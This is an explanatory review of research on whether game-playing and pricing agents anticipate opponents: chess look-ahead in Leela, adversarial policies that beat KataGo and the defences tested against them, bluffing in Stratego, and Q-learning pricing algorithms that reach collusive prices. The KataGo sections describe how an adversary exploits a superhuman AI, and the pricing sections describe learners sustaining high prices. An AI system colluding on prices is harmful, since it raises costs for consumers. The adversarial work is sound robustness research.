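Cruz also tested whether the network represents moves further ahead. In a seven-move line, the seventh move is the player's fourth. Patching its landing square had a small effect in most groups of puzzles, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. The fifth move produced clearer effects, but they varied a lot between groups. Seven moves seems to be about the limit of what these methods can detect.

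A future move has the strongest effect when the opponent has just captured on the square where the player last landed and the player then moves elsewhere. The effect is weakest when the player lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, as in a recapture. Cruz found the same order for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth and seventh moves in some groups. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths, much as the Sokoban network reuses one small set of weights to extend a route. But a mechanism that recognises common exchanges of pieces could produce similar results, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

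Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz looked for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where the two moves led to different third moves. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. In these puzzles, patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. L12H12 also appeared to carry information separately within each line.

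This is closer to response anticipation than the single-line results, because the network represents different continuations for different candidate moves and its choice of move depends on them. However, the groups Cruz reports are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. The two lines also branch at the player's move. Within each line, Leela had to give one reply by the opponent a probability of at least 70%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network weighs several possible replies to the same move.

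### Solutions lost before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the network represents a good continuation but doesn't play the move that leads to it.

The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if its processing stopped early. Normally only the last layer's numbers go to the policy head, which turns them into a probability for each move. To read an earlier layer, the researchers zeroed out everything that later layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the numbers, and passed the result to the policy head. Each layer can then be treated as a separate player. These players get stronger with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 1,670 at the next-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

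In one puzzle, Black can win by giving up a rook to capture on g4. The probability of this move reaches 88% in layer 10 and is still 61% at the next-to-last layer, but falls to 12% in the final output. The network instead gives the highest probability to a different rook move, which sacrifices nothing and leads to a roughly even position.

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, but selected positions where the solution was the top move in some intermediate layer but not in the output. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line when given the earlier moves. This left 8,648 puzzles. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead.

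The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the one link in L12H12 still lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

That doesn't prove that look-ahead produced every lost solution. The researchers examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the link displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in the head. They treat this as a lower bound because the information can travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the intermediate solution may have relied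 partly on simpler cues.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the network's chosen move. The researchers got this figure by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the result, so the figure doesn't show that the two heads disagree about the original position. They broadly agree about it, since the value head gives it an average winning chance of only 21.6%. The average rises to 75.6% only after the correct move is on the board.

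The tree search looks one move ahead in this way and recovers most of the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues varied the number of positions the full program could examine in its search. They also tried a version that took its move probabilities from the next-to-last layer.

| Positions examined | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network (%) | Forgotten puzzles solved, next-to-last layer (%) |
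|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. The other rows show how much search it takes to override the network's initial choice of move. The last layer helps on other puzzles, though. The next-to-last layer alone solves only 76.7% of the puzzles that the normal network solves.

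Bad training targets don't explain the lost solutions either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the policy head would have learned from the right answer if these positions had occurred in training. They propose that the network learned a general preference for safe play, which works in most games but also affects its choices in rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

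To test this explanation, they pushed the network's activity in a direction that reduced its emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats. They measured threats with a hand-written formula from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, and used a separate set of 10,000 puzzles to choose the strength of the push. Pushing at the next-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the separate set, the share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, well above what random pushes achieved.

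This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the push does more than recover solutions the network had already found. With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Since most of these puzzles reward aggressive play, making the network more aggressive would probably help even where it had no solution to recover. A follow-up test supports the researchers' account more directly. When they applied a similar push much earlier, in layer 2, the probabilities in the recovered puzzles stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer.

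The forgotten puzzles show that a network can represent a continuation without playing it. The represented moves still have some influence. In one checkmate puzzle, cutting the L12H12 link reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. But other influences on the output were stronger, so the network played a different move. The same could happen with a prediction about another agent, so a poor move would not prove that a network had not predicted the reply.

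### Does a forced reply need an opponent?

A sceptic could object that the chess results have little to do with anticipating another agent. Anyone who knows the rules and assumes competent play can work out a forced reply from the position, without knowing who the opponent is. On this view, Black's pawn is much like a Sokoban box, which always moves the same way when pushed.

The objection is correct about any particular opponent. Jenner and colleagues adjusted their network to use only the current position, so its move probabilities in a given position are the same whoever is playing, and a partner-swap test couldn't change them. The original network also receives the seven preceding positions, which might contain hints about an opponent's style, but its input doesn't include the opponent's identity or strength. The adjusted version played just as well without the history.

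Unlike predicting what happens to a box, predicting an opponent's reply can require an assumption about what the opponent is trying to do. In the knight puzzle, Black has only one response, so the rules alone may determine it. But the puzzle filter required only that a weak network consider the reply likely, so in other puzzles the opponent may also have worse legal moves. To pick out the likely reply there, a player has to assume that the opponent is trying not to lose. This kind of prediction can apply to competent opponents in general.

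The best move can depend on the particular opponent. Suppose a player can either make a safe move that leads to a draw, worth half a point, or set a trap that wins a full point unless the opponent finds one difficult reply, in which case the player loses. The trap scores nothing against an expert who always finds the reply, but averages 0.8 points against a beginner who finds it one time in five. An agent with a model of each opponent would play safe against the expert and set the trap for the beginner. A network that receives only the board must treat both alike, and Leela's training favours the safe move because the simulated opponent in its search is as strong as Leela.

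Not knowing the opponent matters less in chess than in many other games, because each position has a single equilibrium value. A perfect player could secure that value against anyone, although it might miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. But a trained network only approximates perfect play, and it learned from games between copies of itself. Go programs trained in a similar way have lost to opponents who led them into positions that rarely arise in self-play.

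## Go and Stratego: what self-play teaches an agent to expect

An agent trained by self-play meets only current or past copies of itself. As it improves, so do its opponents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process can approach a Nash equilibrium. A player with an equilibrium policy is guaranteed a minimum average result without having to predict what any particular opponent will do.

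### What an equilibrium guarantees

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who picks each option with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent. Each of the opponent's choices is equally likely to win, draw or lose.

Now suppose the opponent picks rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. The average payoffs per round are

$$
\begin{aligned}
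\text{always rock:}\quad & 0.6(0) + 0.2(-1) + 0.2(+1) = 0\\
\text{always paper:}\quad & 0.6(+1) + 0.2(0) + 0.2(-1) = +0.4\\
\text{always scissors:}\quad & 0.6(-1) + 0.2(+1) + 0.2(0) = -0.4
\end{aligned}
$$

The equilibrium player still averages 0, giving up the 0.4 that paper would earn. In return, its average stays at 0 whatever the opponent does. A player who always picks paper loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

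Exploiting the opponent doesn't require prediction either, since a Q-learner would find paper by trial and error.

Every finite game of this kind has a value $v$, the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee:

$$v = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

An equilibrium policy earns player 1 at least $v$ whatever player 2 does. In Go, if both players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium policy would score at least 50% against any opponent.

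At each step of self-play, the agent learns only to beat its latest copy, so the training doesn't aim directly at this guarantee. If the copy favours rock, the agent switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and it may circle indefinitely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised versions of self-play, such as training against the average of all past play, provably converge to an equilibrium. They wanted to know how close a real program had come to one.

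### KataGo's simulated opponent

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It has a policy head and a value head and learns from its own tree search, much as Leela does in chess.

KataGo's search, like Leela's, uses the same network to guide both players' moves. KataGo therefore anticipates the responses a copy of itself would make, whoever the opponent actually is.

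KataGo's network also has an output that predicts the opponent's next move. It serves only to speed up training, and the program doesn't use it to choose moves.

### An adversary that simulates its victim

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The training procedure was close to KataGo's own, with two important changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't imitate KataGo. And on KataGo's turns, its search sampled moves from KataGo's network:

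$$a \sim \pi_{\text{KataGo}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

This gave the adversary an almost exact model of KataGo playing without search, though it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After restricting when KataGo could pass, the researchers trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing restriction, searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Against KataGo searching 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

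Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium policy would have scored at least 50% against the adversary, so KataGo is a long way from equilibrium.

How much the adversary's predictions contributed is less clear. Letting it search more than 600 positions per move didn't help, which suggests its strategy doesn't depend on looking far ahead. When it played other strong Go programs while still simulating KataGo's replies, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its predictions were often wrong in those games, but its learned habits may also have been specific to KataGo, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

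A player can win without an exact forecast of the opponent's moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same method also beat Leela Zero set to search 100,000 positions per move.

### Wrong replies or wrong evaluations?

KataGo's search simulates a strong opponent, but the adversary is a weak one that makes strange moves. KataGo may have lost because it didn't anticipate them. Its search spends little time on moves to which its policy head assigns a low probability, so it could miss the sequence that leads to the capture.

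Most of the evidence points instead to misjudged positions. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. By then, capturing the ring is the opponent's best move, so a search that assumes strong replies should have lowered this estimate earlier if the network had evaluated the positions correctly. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differ by one stone, which breaks the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. They treat this as a lead for further work, not yet an explanation.

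To repair the weakness, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the trick was already under way. KataGo still played both sides, so the training gave it no model of the adversary. Yet the adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Learning to play ring positions better was enough to stop this particular adversary.

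Anticipation still matters to some extent. KataGo lost less often and evaluated decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. A better forecast of the adversary's moves might also have brought the dangerous positions into the search sooner, but the value head would still have misjudged many of them. This is probably because large rings rarely arise in self-play, so the network has little training in evaluating them.

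### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network works outward from small neighbourhoods, which might have made large rings hard to recognise.

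In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
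| Nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences made attacks harder, and the 4% result shows that search can defeat some attacks. But all the adversaries in the table found another way to win with a ring. The rings differed only subtly, and humans found them all about equally easy to handle. After nine rounds, the defended program could reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not new variations.

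The vision transformer's losses show that KataGo's type of network isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may leave parts of the game unexplored. They also say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. One of the alternatives they suggest is the training method behind DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego.

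### DeepNash: equilibrium play without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. The highest-ranked piece is the 10, but the weak Spy captures it if the Spy is the attacker.

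In Stratego, each side can arrange its hidden pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, so a search can't simply play out continuations from a known position. A good player also has to be unpredictable, because always advancing with strong pieces would reveal which pieces are strong. An equilibrium policy therefore has to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, whereas in Go it can make the same move every time in a given position.

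*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent trained without search or an explicit estimate of the opponent's hidden pieces. DeepNash's network takes in the agent's own pieces, the public information about both sides' pieces and the last 40 moves, and outputs a probability for each possible move.

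To keep self-play from going in circles, they changed the reward. Each player $i$ has a reference policy $\pi_i^{\text{ref}}$, and in the simplest case, where both players move at once, the modified reward is

$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i - \eta \log \frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)} + \eta \log \frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{ref}}(a_{-i})}$$

where $-i$ is the opponent and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy would, and gains reward when the opponent does so. This pulls both players towards their reference policies, so that learning settles down. The policies it settles on are an equilibrium of the modified game, not of the original. The researchers therefore make them the new reference policies and repeat the process. In the idealised version, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium of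 the original game. DeepNash approximates this with a neural network, which the proof doesn't cover.

DeepNash trained only against itself, so its games against humans were a kind of partner-swap test. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in its rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this record overstates DeepNash's strength. Most top players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program whose fixed strategy they could probe over several games. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. Self-play produced a policy that worked well against unfamiliar people, though the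 best of them could still beat it.

### Does a bluff require a model of beliefs?

Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from the Gravon games. In one, DeepNash chased an enemy 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent took for a bluff. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10 as though the Scout were a Spy, which allowed DeepNash to capture a 5 elsewhere a few moves later.

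An agent could learn to bluff without representing anyone's beliefs, as a simple card game shows. People naturally explain DeepNash's moves as attempts to influence what the opponent believed, and the researchers say that they use words like "bluffing" as a human observer might.

Two players each put one chip in the pot. One of them, the bettor, draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and keeps it hidden. The bettor can give up the pot or bet another chip. The other player can then fold, giving up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case a high card wins for the bettor and a low card loses. Suppose the opponent calls with probability $q$. Betting with a low card gains one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, so on average it earns

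$$(1-q)(+1) + q(-2) = 1 - 3q$$

Giving up earns −1, so bluffing is better whenever $q$ is below two thirds. A learner that stores one number for each choice will therefore start to bluff if its opponents fold more than a third of the time, without needing to know why they fold. In equilibrium, the bettor always bets with a high card and bluffs with a third of the low cards, while the opponent calls two thirds of the bets.

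The bluff works because the opponent doesn't know the bettor's card, but the bettor only needs to have learned how often opponents fold. DeepNash could have learned its Stratego bluffs in the same way. If copies of DeepNash tended to retreat when an opponent boldly advanced an unknown piece, advancing a Scout that way would have earned reward.

DeepNash may still represent what its opponents are likely to think, but three illustrative games can't settle the question. Its input already includes which of its own pieces have moved or been revealed, which is much of what the opponent knows about them. The network could adjust its bluffs to this record without working out what the opponent believes. To find a representation of those beliefs, a probe of the network's activations would have to predict what a reasonable opponent would believe about a particular piece, and do so better than the same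 probe on the raw input. Researchers could then alter that representation and check whether the bluff disappears.

### Locating a hidden general

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network trained on another game with hidden information. In Generals.io, two players expand across a map and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only their own territory, the squares next to it, and running totals of both sides' land and armies.

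The training was a very simple form of self-play. The agent always played the current version of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It used no search, human examples or pool of past opponents. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

Most of the network was hard to interpret, but the researchers found one attention head that seemed to track the enemy general. They divided the map into 64 patches and recorded where the head's attention was strongest over 2,048 self-play games. Once the two sides had met, but before the agent had seen the general, attention peaked on the general's patch in 32% of turns and within one patch of it in 79%, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guessing.

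In one game, the head's attention concentrated on a single candidate area even though the agent had seen nothing new of the enemy. The researchers suggest that the network may have treated the lack of an attack as evidence against nearer locations, because an enemy starting there could already have arrived. If so, it was using an expectation about the opponent's behaviour to infer where the opponent had started. But they offer this only as a possible reading of one game, in which the opponent was a copy of the agent.

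Knowing where a general is likely to be is also different from predicting how the opponent will respond to a move. Straka and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the head affects the agent's choices. They found the head by comparing all 56 in the network, so intervening on it would be a useful next step.

### Adding search to Stratego

Sokota and colleagues combined self-play with search in Ataraxos, their Stratego program. Its separate belief network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the visible events of the game. The researchers trained this network on games between copies of Ataraxos, where they knew the true pieces and could supply them as answers.

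Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible sets of hidden pieces. For every candidate move, it plays out continuations up to 40 moves deep, using its own move network for both players. It averages the network's evaluations of the resulting positions, then shifts probability towards the moves with the best averages. A penalty keeps the new probabilities close to those the move network gave before the search.

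Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The match took place in July 2025 and *Nature* published the study in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. This was a harder test than DeepNash faced on Gravon, but it doesn't show that Ataraxos is close to equilibrium, since human opponents can miss weaknesses. KataGo's many users apparently didn't exploit its weakness in the years before Wang and colleagues trained a program to find it.

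The researchers also measured how each part of the search affected playing strength in Elo points, where a 123-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 67%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play by the opponent | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

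Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego. The margins of error for the two middle rows also overlap slightly. The learned beliefs seem to help, but search improves play even with crude beliefs.

The last row is the most relevant to anticipation. Without the penalty, the program relies fully on its simulations and plays far worse than it does with no search. The researchers explain that the search then overfits to quirks of the move network, finding moves that work against Ataraxos's own replies but fail against other opponents. A network without search can make the same kind of error. When the researchers trained a move network on games with random starting arrangements, it improved less, partly because it learned bad assumptions about where opponents put their pieces.

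With the penalty in place, Ataraxos can anticipate responses usefully, although it simulates the same opponent whether it is playing Niemeijer or a beginner. An equilibrium policy can be safe without telling them apart, but only when one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving is different because both sides can lose. If everyone keeps left, or everyone keeps right, no driver gains by switching, but a driver used to keeping left will crash on meeting one who keeps right. Self-play therefore doesn't give an agent the same safety when it cooks with a human partner or negotiates in Diplomacy, or when two sellers could both profit from keeping prices high.

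## Pricing algorithms: whether learned retaliation is strategic

Two competing sellers both profit from high prices, but each can earn more for a while by undercutting the other. High prices are therefore likely to last only if something discourages undercutting, such as the prospect that the competitor will cut its own price in return. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple reinforcement learners reach high prices on their own and defend them by cutting prices when a competitor undercuts them. Economists call high prices collusive only if rewards and punishments give firms a reason to maintain them, not if they last only because no firm has found the profitable price cut.

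### A market with two Q-learners

In the simulated market, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

$$D_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices and the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns $(p_1 - 1)D_1$. If the firms met only once, they would both charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. The price that maximises their joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.93.

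Each firm uses its own Q-learner to choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The Q-learner's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and 3,375 stored values, one for each price in each state. The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and gradually explore less. Calvano and colleagues ended training once neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. In their main experiment of 1,000 sessions, average profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

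Like any Q-learner, a trained pricing algorithm only looks up stored values and can't predict its competitor's price. But two such algorithms could still have learned policies that work like threats, with each reacting to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable.

### The forced price cut

To look for such threats, Calvano and colleagues let two trained pricing algorithms settle at their usual prices, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. Both then went back to following their learned policies.

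When both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 per period. If one cuts its price to about 1.60, its profit rises to roughly 0.36. In the next period the other firm's algorithm lowers its price to about 1.54, and both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first lost more during the recovery than it had gained from the cut.

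Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation, and other results supported that reading. Profits stayed close to the competitive level when the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, and when they gave little weight to future profits. Across training settings, profits were higher where the algorithms reacted more strongly to price cuts. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be odd if they were simply drifting back to their stable level.

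They also noticed that the forced cheater lowered its price as soon as it regained control, even though its competitor's last price was still high. They concluded that the cheater must be "anticipating the punishment". But a learned habit would produce the same behaviour if low prices had earned more in that state during training.

### When a threat deters

A trigger strategy keeps prices high as long as the other firm does and punishes a departure. The best-known version, grim trigger, returns to the competitive price forever after a single undercut. A punishment deters undercutting if it costs the cheater at least as much as the cheater gained. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, state the condition as

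$$\underbrace{\Delta_j}_{\text{gain from deviating}} \;\le\; \underbrace{v_j(\text{path continues}) - v_j(\text{punishment})}_{\text{loss from punishment}}$$

where $v_j$ is firm $j$'s discounted profit from the next period on. The condition must also hold during the punishment, since otherwise a firm would do better by not carrying it out. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that colluding Q-learners satisfy this condition, and they describe it as a modelling assumption motivated by the 2020 experiments.

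At least one Q-learner seems to have learned a working deterrent. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller market in which 60 customers buy from the cheaper firm and pay at most 4. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and production costs nothing. After training against other algorithms, the Q-learner charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise charged 1.

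If both firms follow this rule, each earns 120 per period. A firm that undercuts to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180. In the next period both charge 1 and earn 30 each, and then both return to 4. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

$$120 + 120\delta \;\ge\; 180 + 30\delta$$

which holds when the discount factor $\delta$ is at least 2/3. Both this experiment and the larger market use 0.95, so undercutting doesn't pay. Undercutting every time the price returns to 4 doesn't pay either, because it earns 180 and 30 in alternate periods, an average of 105.

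This rule is a useful comparison for the algorithms in the larger market because it shows how a real deterrent behaves in the same tests.

### A price rise gets the same reaction

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the market of Calvano and colleagues and then switched learning off. They measured prices with a collusion index,

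$$\text{CI} = \frac{\bar{p} - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average price, $p^N$ the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.67.

The original pattern reappeared. After one algorithm was forced to undercut the other, the other lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or repeating price cycle.

The researchers then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. This benefits the other algorithm, so there is no reason to discourage it. Yet in 960 pairs the other algorithm cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered as before.

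This alone doesn't rule out punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a trigger strategy may react to any departure from the agreed price. The rule that Normann and colleagues found does so. If one firm raises its price from 4 to 5, the other charges 1 in the next period.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give more weight to a second result. With learning off, each of the 225 states has only one possible next state, so every pair must eventually settle at a fixed price or in a cycle. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same fixed price or cycle. Such a pair will return to its usual prices whatever disturbs them. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that cooperation was robust.

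Algorithms with random stored values returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking about 14 periods on average. Trained algorithms did so in 99% of trials, taking an average of five periods. A return to earlier prices is therefore weak evidence of learned punishment, although training makes it faster and more reliable.

Reaching the same outcome from every state is also weaker evidence against punishment than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest. If two firms follow the rule from the smaller market, all 36 states lead to a price of 4 within two periods, yet the rule still makes undercutting unprofitable.

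Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, made a similar comparison between trained and untrained algorithms. When both firms updated their prices at the same time, a clustering program could separate the two groups by their reactions to price cuts. The researchers describe the trained reactions as reward and punishment. The comparison shows that training shaped these reactions, but it doesn't test whether they would deter a competitor that was free to choose its best response.

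Prices may fall after a disturbance in either direction for a simpler reason. Early in training, each algorithm faces a competitor that prices almost at random. With this demand curve, the most profitable price against such a competitor is a little under 1.6. If the algorithms seldom visit a state later on, the values stored for that state may still be highest near that price. Any disturbance would then move the pair into states where both charge fairly low prices, and larger cuts would follow small ones. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

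### Facing an opponent that punishes

If the algorithms had learned to keep prices high to avoid retaliation, they might be expected to cooperate with a seller that does retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 trained algorithms with a scripted grim-trigger seller, starting from a shared high price. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut the seller and triggered permanently low prices.

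However, the algorithms could not recognise the threat, because they received only the previous period's prices. At the start, these were the same as they would have been with a seller that never reacted. Algorithms that had settled on a different high price in training also started from an unfamiliar state. The test therefore shows that most of the algorithms had not learned a general caution about undercutting, though they might have learned to avoid it in the states they reached with their training partner.

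A table with one period of memory can hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand in the same format of 225 states and 15 prices. One charged the competitive price whenever the competitor's last price was below a threshold. When a scripted competitor undercut for five periods, the rule punished it for exactly five periods and then cooperated again. The other rule used its own last price as a marker that punishment had begun, and it never returned to the high price. These examples don't show how easily Q-learning would find such rules.

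### New partners

Calvano and colleagues had already tried a version of the partner-swap test, re-pairing trained algorithms and letting them continue to learn. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Because the algorithms kept learning, the recovery is weak evidence of what they had learned before the swap.

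Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning switched off and randomly paired algorithms from different training runs. Across 2,000 of these pairings, the collusion index averaged 0.134, compared with 0.669 for the original pairs. Prices fell below the competitive level in 7.4% of the new pairings.

This could happen even to algorithms with genuine trigger strategies. If one expects a price of 1.78 and the other 1.85, each will treat the other's price as cheating. The researchers therefore looked separately at algorithms whose original pairs had settled on the same price, but these did no better, averaging 0.138. The index is an average over all 225 starting states, so a high score depends on how well two algorithms can return to a high price together. Algorithms from different pairs mostly couldn't do this, although the original pairs could.

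Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe an earlier experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, in which collusion survived a change of partner if each algorithm could observe only its own last price. Such an algorithm can't respond to an undercut, so its high prices can't depend on retaliation.

Conjeaud and colleagues studied an even simpler case, Q-learners with no memory of prices. These can also reach high prices, provided they keep exploring a little and update at the same time. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low. While both algorithms charge the low price, its stored value falls for both, and the value of the unused high price doesn't change. Eventually the low price's value drops below the high price's for both at about the same time, so they switch to the high price together and earn more. If they update at different times, the first to switch faces a competitor still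 charging the low price, and the high price doesn't become established. In the simulations, the high profits largely disappeared when updates were independent.

The algorithms in the original experiment have a memory, and Calvano and colleagues saw only modest gains without it, so this mechanism probably isn't the whole explanation there. But it does show that high prices can arise among learners that cannot punish each other.

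### The best deviation

The most direct test of deterrence is to calculate how much a competitor could earn if it planned its prices against a trained algorithm. With learning off, the partner's price in state $s$ is a fixed number $f(s)$, which turns the market into a single-agent problem with 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved it exactly, using the standard equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_{p}\left[\pi\big(p, f(s)\big) + 0.95\,V^*\big(p, f(s)\big)\right]$$

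where $\pi$ is the planner's profit in the current period and the two prices $p$ and $f(s)$ form the next state. The solution takes into account everything the partner will do in response, over any number of periods.

They first repeated the original test, in which one algorithm undercuts the other for one period and then returns to its learned policy. This deviation lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%. The average gain from the cut was 0.035, and the average loss afterwards was 0.208. The best plan, by contrast, raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing a best response, and both were doing so in only one pair.

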